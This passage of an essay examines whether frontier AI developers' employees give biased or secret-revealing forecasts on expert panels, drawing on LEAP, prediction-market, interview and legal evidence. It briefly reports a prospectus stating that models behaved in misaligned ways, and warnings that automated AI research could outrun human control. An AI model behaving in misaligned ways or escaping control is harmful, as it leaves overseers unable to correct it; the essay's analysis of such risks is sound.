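Even the effect of equity is unclear, because talk of danger could lower a company's value or could suggest to investors that its models are powerful. According to Mint, the first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. Investors still wanted several times as many shares as were available. This is weak evidence, because the law requires companies to list risks and many buyers will not have read them, but it doesn't suggest that a candid panelist would ruin their colleagues financially.

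The effect of loyalty is no easier to predict, because a company's message can change with its audience. In July 2026 Anthropic endorsed a public warning that AI progress might run beyond human control. In October it filed its prospectus, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks plays down the danger "quite a lot". He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). An employee who repeated the company's position might therefore have given different answers in July and October.

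Loyalty can also raise an insider's estimate of total risk. An employee may believe that AI is dangerous mainly because less careful companies are building it, which flatters their employer but leads to a high estimate for the industry. To detect this, an organiser would have to ask about named developers separately and check whether each company's staff rate their own employer as unusually safe.

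### Auditors, company markets and nuclear costs

Other fields have studied conflicted experts for much longer. Company auditors are an obvious comparison, because they must judge a client's accounts impartially while the client pays them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after a series of US financial scandals, proposes moral seduction theory, the idea that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Asking such people whether they can be objective is unlikely to reveal much, since they would sincerely say yes.

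Some evidence for sincere bias comes from comparing people's public statements with their private judgements. Someone who knowingly shades the truth should give a more accurate figure in private, when only accuracy counts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found little sign of this. Affiliation with an interested party easily swayed participants' judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private judgements were consistent with their public ones. The researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

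Another possible explanation is that people adjust their private views to fit what they have already said publicly. Under either explanation, the result is bad news for organisers who rely on accuracy prizes to keep insiders objective. It also suggests that insiders can be biased without owning shares, since taking a side may be enough. Selling all their equity before joining a panel might therefore remove less of the bias than it appears to.

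Company prediction markets provide evidence from people at their real jobs. Employees trade on questions such as when a product will launch or how much it will sell. Google ran what was then the largest known experiment of this kind. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that Google employees' trading was too optimistic overall, and that new hires tended to be on the optimistic side. The bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising.

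The finding about share prices is particularly relevant to insiders with equity. Cowgill and colleagues found that employees' forecasts were more biased on days when the share price rose. Some increase in the forecasts may have been justified, since a rising price might reflect real good news about the company, but they rose further than the outcomes warranted. The data don't show whether this was because employees felt richer or just more cheerful. As a precaution, an organiser can easily avoid surveying a developer's staff in the week of its stock market listing.

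New hires may be optimistic because people join companies they already believe in, and experience may then wear away some of that optimism. Another possible explanation is that enthusiastic newcomers trade more. Either way, length of service is worth recording, since LEAP panelists from the same developer could give different answers mainly because one of them joined recently.

Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also made similar trades. Averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share, so ten insiders from one team may add much less to a panel than ten people who have never met.

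The markets were useful despite these biases, which suggests that a biased group can still be worth listening to. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a company they call Firm X. They found some biases but also better forecasts than the alternatives available to the companies, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). A later account in Asterisk, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, is less enthusiastic and describes a mixed record across many companies.

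The benchmark example from earlier can show how much bias is tolerable. The outsider's forecast of the year-end score had a standard deviation of 12 points and the insider's about 3.8. A forecast's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Assuming the outsider has no bias, the insider does better as long as

bias² + 3.8² < 12²,

which means a bias of less than about 11.4 points.

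The limit is the same for the question about a distant date, because the extra uncertainty adds the same amount to both sides, but the bias is much harder to detect. A consistent error of 11 points is about three times the insider's standard deviation on the year-end question, so one result would probably make people suspicious. On the distant question, the standard deviation is about 30 points, so organisers would need nearly 30 independent results for a bias that size to stand out at two standard errors, and they won't have that many about 2050 any time soon.

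The direction of an expert's bias can be hard to guess from their employer. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations from the US and Europe on what nuclear power would cost in 2030. Industry experts gave cost estimates 32% higher than academics did, although they might be expected to promote their own technology by predicting low costs. Public-sector experts' estimates were 14% higher than those of academics.

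Industry experts may have known more about how reactor projects go wrong. They may also have wanted governments to think that nuclear power needed more support, or have become gloomy after years of delays. The difference between the groups doesn't show which explanation is right, but it was large. The range between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of the expert's median estimate, so the gap between industry and academia was more than half as wide as a typical expert's range.

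Where experts lived mattered almost as much as who employed them. The median expected cost was 22% lower among US experts than among Europeans, but few organisers would exclude Americans for that reason.

Private-sector experts also tend to be more confident than academics and public-sector experts. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) found this general pattern across 16 elicitations with 169 experts on five energy technologies, although the effect of affiliation varied by technology. If the same is true in AI, insiders will give narrower ranges than other panelists. Those ranges could reflect greater knowledge or overconfidence, and readers can't tell which from the ranges alone.

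### The employees' letter as evidence about loyalty

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

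The letter doesn't show that insiders will speak against their employers' interests, because the employers agreed with it. An employee needs little courage to sign a letter that their chief executive has signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the companies' statements. Anthropic said "We support this petition", and OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to the work.

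The request was also mild. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. A policy expert who had spoken to many signatories told her that they didn't want a pause. The tools they asked for would apply to the whole industry, so no developer would fall behind a rival. The statement also describes the competitive pressure that stops each company from slowing down alone, which loyal employees can use to explain their company's speed.

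A much better test of loyalty would be a letter in which one developer's staff, against management's wishes, asked their employer to stop while its rivals carried on. *Pacing the Frontier* can't show how many people would sign such a letter.

The warning is more informative about equity. If owning shares reliably kept people quiet, we would not expect hundreds of employees with large holdings to sign a warning that their industry could lose control of its products. Some went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". This shows at least that some insiders are willing to discuss catastrophe in public.

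A few comments also suggest that insiders don't always exaggerate AI's progress. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years working on evaluating capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock". If they remember correctly, both had been predicting too little progress. However, they are only two people, and people who felt shocked were probably more likely to sign and to comment.

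A signature is a poor substitute for a probability estimate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who signed the statement despite thinking that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Mowshowitz concludes that many employees of the major developers are "terrified", which may be true of some but is more than the statement itself supports.

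The letter's signing rates are hard to interpret. An informal count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried about AI, which would be selection. Its staff may have followed their chief executive and co-founders, which would be loyalty, or they may have heard about the letter from colleagues. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, and the employees who didn't sign include people who disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw the letter.

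## Comparing insiders' answers with other panelists' and with outcomes

An organiser worried about insiders' bias would want to compare their forecasts with other people's. Several published studies come close to this, but most compare "industry" or "AI experts" with everyone else rather than singling out staff of frontier developers. A large survey found almost no difference between groups, while a small set of interviews found a clear one.

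### The missing difference in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairings of LEAP's four expert groups on 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly meant either more or less AI progress. Of these 408 tests, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers call the result similar to chance and say it raises questions about the popular idea that AI companies' employees expect faster progress than other people do.

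Still, 32 is noticeably more than 20, and chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent. They aren't, because the same people answered many questions and often gave three numbers for each date. A few unusual policy experts could produce many significant results by luck, so we can't tell from the count whether the groups differ. The count also combines all six pairs of groups. Half of the tests involved the industry group, and if all 32 differences came from that half, industry employees would have differed from other experts in 16% of their tests.

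The groups are also small, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. A standard formula gives the smallest difference that a test is likely to find:

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and *d* is the difference, in standard deviations of individual answers, that a test at the 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. For LEAP's 76 industry employees against the 263 other experts, *d* is about 0.37. For the 20 people at five leading companies against the other 319 experts, it is about 0.65.

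On LEAP's question about the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points. The median expert said 18%, and the middle half of experts gave answers between 9% and 30%, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. If staff at the five companies expected 28% on average and everyone else expected 18%, a test would miss the difference one time in five. If staff expected 25%, it would miss the difference half the time.

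These figures slightly overstate LEAP's ability to detect differences, because no single survey included all 76 industry employees. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 57 industry professionals among 277 experts, which raises the smallest detectable difference between industry and the rest from 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations. Murphy and colleagues' tests compared industry with one other group at a time, so the smallest difference they could detect was about half a standard deviation.

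A real difference between insiders and outsiders is even harder to detect because most of the industry group works outside the leading companies. Suppose the 20 people at the leading companies expect more progress than outsiders do by a full standard deviation, and the other 56 people in the group think as outsiders do. The group's average is then about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than everyone else's. A test of the whole group against all the other experts would miss this difference about half the time.

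Murphy and colleagues reweighted their panel, raising the share of staff from top AI labs from 8% to 16%, and the headline results barely changed. This is only limited, indirect evidence that insiders answer like other panelists, because the results would barely change even if insiders' answers were quite different. If their average on the working-hours question were 10 points higher than everyone else's, the extra weight would raise the panel's average by only 0.8 points. The researchers also changed other groups' weights at the same time, which could have hidden a shift that small.

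An organiser comparing insiders' answers with those of 300 other panelists needs about 35 insiders to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 120 to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.

### What interviewers heard at the developers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, talked to far fewer people but asked them directly about their reasons. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

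The interviews were about AI taking over AI research. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, until the process no longer needs people.

Most insiders saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. They were also more sceptical of explosive growth, and most participants who had little concern about automated research were academics. Former employees had mixed views.

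Some participants didn't fit the division. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. An employee of a frontier developer thought change would be gradual, and objected to the idea that "one day somebody will try it and get it working". Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have been among them.

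With groups this small, chance can easily produce a gap. Suppose six of the seven insiders and four of the nine academics had described the path as clear. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven even if the two groups held the same views. Field and colleagues also recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and through contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably brought in people who had already thought a lot about the subject.

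The way the answers were sorted could have widened the gap. Anthropic's model Claude classified each transcript for the charts that compare groups, and the example prompt in the appendix includes the participant's type of organisation. A label such as "Frontier Lab" or "Academia" may therefore have biased the classification of ambiguous remarks towards the stereotype of that group. Leaving out the label would have been an easy fix. No second person checked the themes that the first author drew from the transcripts, so we don't know how much another reader would have changed.

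The interviews are more useful for participants' explanations of the divide. A former employee of a frontier developer thought first-hand experience mattered most, because people inside the companies remember what the models could do two years earlier and which arguments for an imminent slowdown turned out to be wrong. Other participants pointed out that strong believers tend to leave academia for the developers, and sceptics said companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

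Academics described pressures of their own. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". A PhD student said that researchers who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and an employee of a frontier developer thought that academics who discussed it might lose funding. Such pressures may lead academics to understate how rapidly they expect AI to progress, just as insiders may overstate it. When the two groups' answers differ, the outsiders' answers may therefore be biased too.

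Insiders' reasons did not always depend on inside information. One current employee of a frontier developer planned on the assumption, taken from METR's published measurements, that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. They thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would mean AI could complete them around spring 2027. An academic could have made the same forecast from the same measurements, and the difference lay in how much each would trust the trend.

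LEAP and the interviews may both be right. LEAP's early questions covered subjects such as drug sales, electricity use and driverless taxis, on which AI developers' employees have little reason to differ from other panelists. Field and colleagues asked about AI research itself, which insiders see every day. Insiders could give the same answers as other panelists on most of a panel's questions and still differ greatly on whether AI progress will speed itself up.

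### When the developers' staff forecast the economy

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In most of their results, they combine the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". The industry professionals also correspond only loosely to employees of frontier developers, because the researchers sent 454 invitations to staff at companies with leading language models and 1,755 to staff at well-funded AI start-ups, with some overlap between the two lists.

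They asked for forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first with no assumption about AI and then supposing that AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which they call the rapid scenario. The medians were:

| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
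| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the years to 2029, the groups' forecasts are almost identical unless they assume rapid progress, and even then they are close. The company employees' median was also about 2.5% when they made no assumption about AI. The groups differ more in the last column. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, compared with about 20 years at 3.5%.

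Inside information about unreleased models probably doesn't explain that gap, because everyone assumed the same capabilities in 2030. AI experts may expect much more progress between 2030 and 2050, or think the economy will make better use of capable machines. Because the results are pooled, the 25 policy professionals could also account for much of the difference.

Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. The pattern in LEAP seems similar. Even if staff at the five leading companies differed from other LEAP experts by 0.65 standard deviations, this would account for only about 2% of the variation in experts' answers, so knowing that a panelist works at one of these companies would do very little to help a reader predict that panelist's answers.

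Karger and colleagues attribute most of experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less to different beliefs about how soon such AI will arrive, which is mostly what insiders have special knowledge about.

Insiders and outsiders may also give similar forecasts because insiders' statements have influenced outsiders. In LEAP's second wave, panelists estimated the probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Experts who gave high probabilities most often cited a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. Most panelists who gave low probabilities didn't mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. A developer's optimism can therefore raise a panel's median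 forecast even if none of its employees take part.

### Who has been right so far

To check whether any group is right, organisers need questions whose answers are now known, because agreement between groups doesn't measure accuracy. The best collection comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered climate change, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

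Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, easily small enough to be luck. Typical individuals in both groups were less accurate than a forecast of no change and a forecast that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

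AI was an exception to the tie between experts and superforecasters. Both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were further off:

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
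| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

People who know AI well may forecast it better, but the four results that suggest this are weaker evidence than they look. Each depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, so anyone who was generally optimistic about AI would have done well on all four. A panelist who expected rapid progress because of inside information would get the same high score as one who expected it because of a large shareholding.

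Experts in the tournament were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI. On the climate questions, progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes of it. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

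None of these results are broken down by employer, so they can't settle whether insiders are better forecasters than other experts. To find out, an organiser should include questions on which optimism about AI progress would make forecasts less accurate, such as how quickly hospitals will adopt a new AI tool or how soon robots will be common in homes. If insiders do well on those too, their accuracy probably comes from knowledge rather than optimism. It would also help to ask them about other companies' models, since an employee who correctly predicts only their own employer's release may have seen the release schedule.

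More recent panels have also underestimated AI, as LEAP's forecasts for programming and for METR's time horizons did. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. At the time, the record was 19%. Some panelists took comfort from the fact that models solved less than 10% of the much harder problems in Tier 4. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

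The Forecasting Research Institute concluded, after the programming result, that recent scores suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Some caution is needed because a forecast of the best score by a future date can prove too low before that date, since a record can't go down, but can't prove too high until the date arrives. The first results from any panel like LEAP will therefore tend to be underestimates, and a fair assessment has to wait until the deadlines for the higher forecasts have also passed. This doesn't explain the tournament's errors, since most of those questions concerned dates that have now passed.

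### Company leaders' forecasts

Leaders of frontier developers have mostly been more optimistic than the panels. Few of their predictions have come due, and fewer still are precise enough to score. Murphy and colleagues collected several of them:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 |
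| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | Human-level AI probably developed during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | Between 2026 and 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, August 2025 | AI with all of humans' cognitive abilities, perhaps in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |

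Musk's deadline is the only one in the table that has fully passed, and on most readings he was wrong. Even in April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and many people can complete longer tasks. But Musk could still dispute that he was wrong, because "increasingly likely" isn't a probability and he didn't specify a test of intelligence. A LEAP panelist complained that he had been making premature promises about self-driving cars for years.

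Another panelist called a more specific forecast by Amodei, that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, "a fantastic dud". The date was certainly wrong for the United States as a whole. But in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and its employees have unusually good access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. Even so, adding a year to Amodei's forecast would have given a reader a better idea of what was coming at Anthropic than ignoring it.

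So far, leaders have set dates that were too early, while the panels have expected too little progress on the benchmarks that have resolved. An average of the two might have been more accurate than either, but the sample is too small to support much confidence in that.

Murphy and colleagues contrast leaders' predictions with the LEAP panel's average of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, though they admit that the two can't be compared directly. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* gives one reason, that panelists were predicting one another's choices. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would one who is 99% sure. The 23% is likewise a predicted share of panelists, so we can't treat it as the probability of rapid progress and compare it with Amodei's prediction.

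Leaders' statements are also a poor guide to what their employees privately think. The executives' predictions that people remember are the striking ones, whereas a panel's organisers invite people whether or not they have anything striking to say. Executives usually speak without giving probabilities, to an audience that includes investors. The few predictions in the table also come from only four people, whose companies employ thousands, and those four disagree with one another by several years.

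Little is known about employees' expectations, but they seem to vary more than the public statements do. Field and colleagues' seven insiders included one who expected gradual change, and some former employees saw major obstacles to automating AI research. The two signatories of the July 2026 letter who said the pace of progress had surprised them also seem to have expected less progress than their industry's leaders did.

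### Why a good record doesn't settle the long-run question

Even if insiders prove to be the most accurate forecasters of next year's benchmarks, they would not necessarily be the most accurate about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

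With at most 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily go undetected. Thirty-eight questions are also a noisy measure of skill, particularly since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so a weak link between accuracy and long-run views could still emerge when the next set of questions resolves in 2030. For now, an organiser can't use short-run scores to decide whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

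There is also a simple reason why the two skills might not go together. We can think of the risk as the chance that AI becomes extremely capable by some date, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. (This leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI.) Imagine an insider and an outsider who answer as follows:

| | Chance of extremely capable AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk |
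|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Outsider | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Benchmark questions test only the first column, the pace of progress. If AI progresses quickly over the next few years, the insider will have the better record and may seem more trustworthy, but almost all of their disagreement is about the danger in the second column, where neither has a record. If the insider is right about the pace and the outsider is right about the danger, the overall risk is 60% × 20%, or 12%, which is higher than either of them thinks.

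## Asking people bound by confidentiality, and disclosing who they are

An organiser can learn how insiders' views of the danger differ from outsiders' only if insiders feel able to share them. Some insiders have a legal duty to keep certain facts secret. Others could lawfully answer but fear the consequences if their employer found out. Anonymity helps with fear, but the legal duty needs a different remedy, because an employee who tells the organiser a secret has usually broken a confidentiality agreement even if the organiser never publishes it.

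Fear also affects answers to more questions than the legal duty of confidentiality does. Confidentiality agreements protect facts such as test results and launch dates. An employee's opinion on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is rarely a company secret, but they may well not want their manager to read it.

### What contracts and the law restrict

Employment contracts at technology companies normally forbid staff to share confidential information. Many companies also want staff to ask permission before they speak publicly or take paid work elsewhere, and serving on LEAP's panel, which pays experts $2,000 a year, might count as such work. Insiders are less likely to break a rule if the organiser tells them to get permission first, but their employer then learns who they are and can decide which of them take part. It may be better to send each insider a short description of the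 topics, the payment and who will see the answers, so that they can check it against their contract.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover opinions and public facts as well as secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign one with no end date, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI then said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from it. Other exit agreements may still bind former employees on a panel. If an organiser asks panelists about such agreements, the form needs a "prefer not to say" option, because some people may not be allowed to answer.

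US securities rules also limit what a company can say publicly while it prepares to list its shares, and its lawyers may tell all staff to say nothing. An organiser surveying OpenAI's staff in the months before its planned listing can expect more refusals than usual. After a listing, Regulation FD stops a company's senior officials from giving important unpublished information to selected investors. This would be a concern for a chief scientist on a panel with fund managers, but usually not for a junior engineer.

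Other panelists could also misuse what an insider reveals. Anyone who sees a well-informed forecast before publication could use it to trade shares or bet on a prediction market, as some developers' employees allegedly did with their companies' secrets. Organisers should require their staff and the panelists to agree not to do either until the results are published.

Whistleblower laws offer little protection to someone answering a survey, because they mostly cover reports to particular recipients about wrongdoing or danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, has special protections for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has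 broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. It does not list research institutes running surveys as recipients.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers more people, including former employees and independent contractors, but it too deals with disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects former staff and contractors, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. The directive normally requires people to report within their organisation or to an authority, and it protects those who go public only in limited cases, such as when danger is imminent or the authority has failed to act.

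It would be hard to argue under any of these laws that answering "30%" to a question about catastrophe is a protected report. An organiser should say so in the invitation and tell insiders where they can report something serious, in case anyone mistakes the survey for a legally protected way to report concerns.

Disclosure laws also leave many interesting facts secret, such as how much of a developer's research is now done by AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that mandatory reporting frameworks, including those in California, New York and the EU, either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should measure. Some developers publish figures voluntarily, but insiders who know the rest generally have to keep it confidential.

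### Fear of consequences

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all safety researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says a manager told him he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

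OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that they were still extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement). Outsiders can't tell who is right, and OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without repeating the secrets.

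Whoever is right, the dispute matters to a panel's organiser because an employee who reads both accounts still doesn't know what the three researchers shared, and so can't tell what they could safely share themselves. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee could reasonably have the same worry even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. OpenAI's earlier dismissal, in April 2024, of two researchers for alleged leaks gave staff no more guidance, since it was unclear what information they were supposed to have leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

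Many employees would see a panel on AI risk as an outside safety group. If the most worried employees are also the most afraid to take part, those who do take part will be less worried than their colleagues.

However, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers put their names to the July letter on pacing AI. Insiders interviewed by Field and colleagues said they regularly discussed AI improving itself at work, and one had been impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised the subject. But talking to colleagues is safer than talking to outsiders. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not given up on outside evaluators altogether, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentioned the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators" on 19 November.

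### How a probability can give away a secret

An insider's forecast can reveal a secret even without a written explanation. Suppose 12 panelists forecast the probability that a developer will release its next model by 31 March. Eleven outsiders say 40%, and the twelfth panelist, who works for the developer, says 97%.

A probability of 40% means odds of about 0.67 to 1, and 97% means odds of about 32 to 1. To move from one to the other, a careful forecaster would need evidence nearly 50 times as likely to appear if the release is coming as if it isn't. Rumours are seldom that good, but a launch schedule could be. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance that the insider has seen the schedule, and who otherwise ignores the answer, should now put the probability of a release at

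0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 80%.

One number has doubled the reader's estimate. An answer of 2% would have revealed just as much, since it would suggest that the developer had postponed the launch.

Publishing only the median, which is still 40%, would hide the insider's answer. The mean is 44.75%, which looks harmless. But if the organiser also publishes the outsiders' mean of 40%, anyone can work out the missing answer:

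12 × 44.75 − 11 × 40 = 97.

Leaving a question blank can also reveal information. Suppose an insider skips one question in ten because the answer depends on a secret, and one in twenty of the rest because they are tired or bored. There is then a 69% chance that any given blank is due to a secret. The blank doesn't show whether the secret would raise or lower the insider's answer, unless employees have something to hide only when a release is close.

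Long-run questions are much safer. In the earlier benchmark example, the insider's and outsider's forecasts for a distant date differed by far less than the uncertainty in either, so nobody could work out an internal test score from the difference. The risk of a leak is greatest on questions about the next few months, which are also the questions insiders know most about.

### What an organiser can do

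Telling panelists not to use confidential facts won't keep those facts from affecting their forecasts, because people can't forecast as if they didn't know something. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a historical event and judged how likely its possible outcomes had been. Those who had learned the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know it.

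In the benchmark example, an outsider expected a score of 60 and an insider who had seen an internal result expected about 71. If the organiser tells the insider to ignore that result, they might answer 65. Nobody, including the insider, can tell whether the extra five points come from the internal result or from a better understanding of the public evidence. The insider might also overcorrect and answer 55, a worse forecast than they would have given if they had never seen the result.

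Accuracy prizes make the instruction even harder to follow. Under the Brier score, an insider who believes 97% but writes 40% has an expected penalty of

(0.40 − 0.97)² + 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.35,

compared with 0.03 for writing 97%. The organiser would be asking insiders to keep a secret while paying them to reveal it. Insiders' answers to such questions should not count toward prizes.

It is safer to ask insiders to skip certain topics entirely. Before seeing any questions, an insider could agree to skip all those about their own employer's models for the next six months. The organiser would then learn nothing from their blanks, because they would have skipped those questions whatever they knew. However, the panel loses some of its best-informed forecasts, and questions about the best model from any company remain a problem, since that model may come from the insider's employer. An insider who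 has seen nothing relevant could answer those questions, but the organiser would then learn that they have seen nothing. A strict panel should have insiders skip these questions too.

Panelists should also be free to skip other questions, as they were in Field and colleagues' interviews. This reduces the pressure to make up an answer, but the organiser then has to hide which questions each panelist skipped as carefully as their forecasts.

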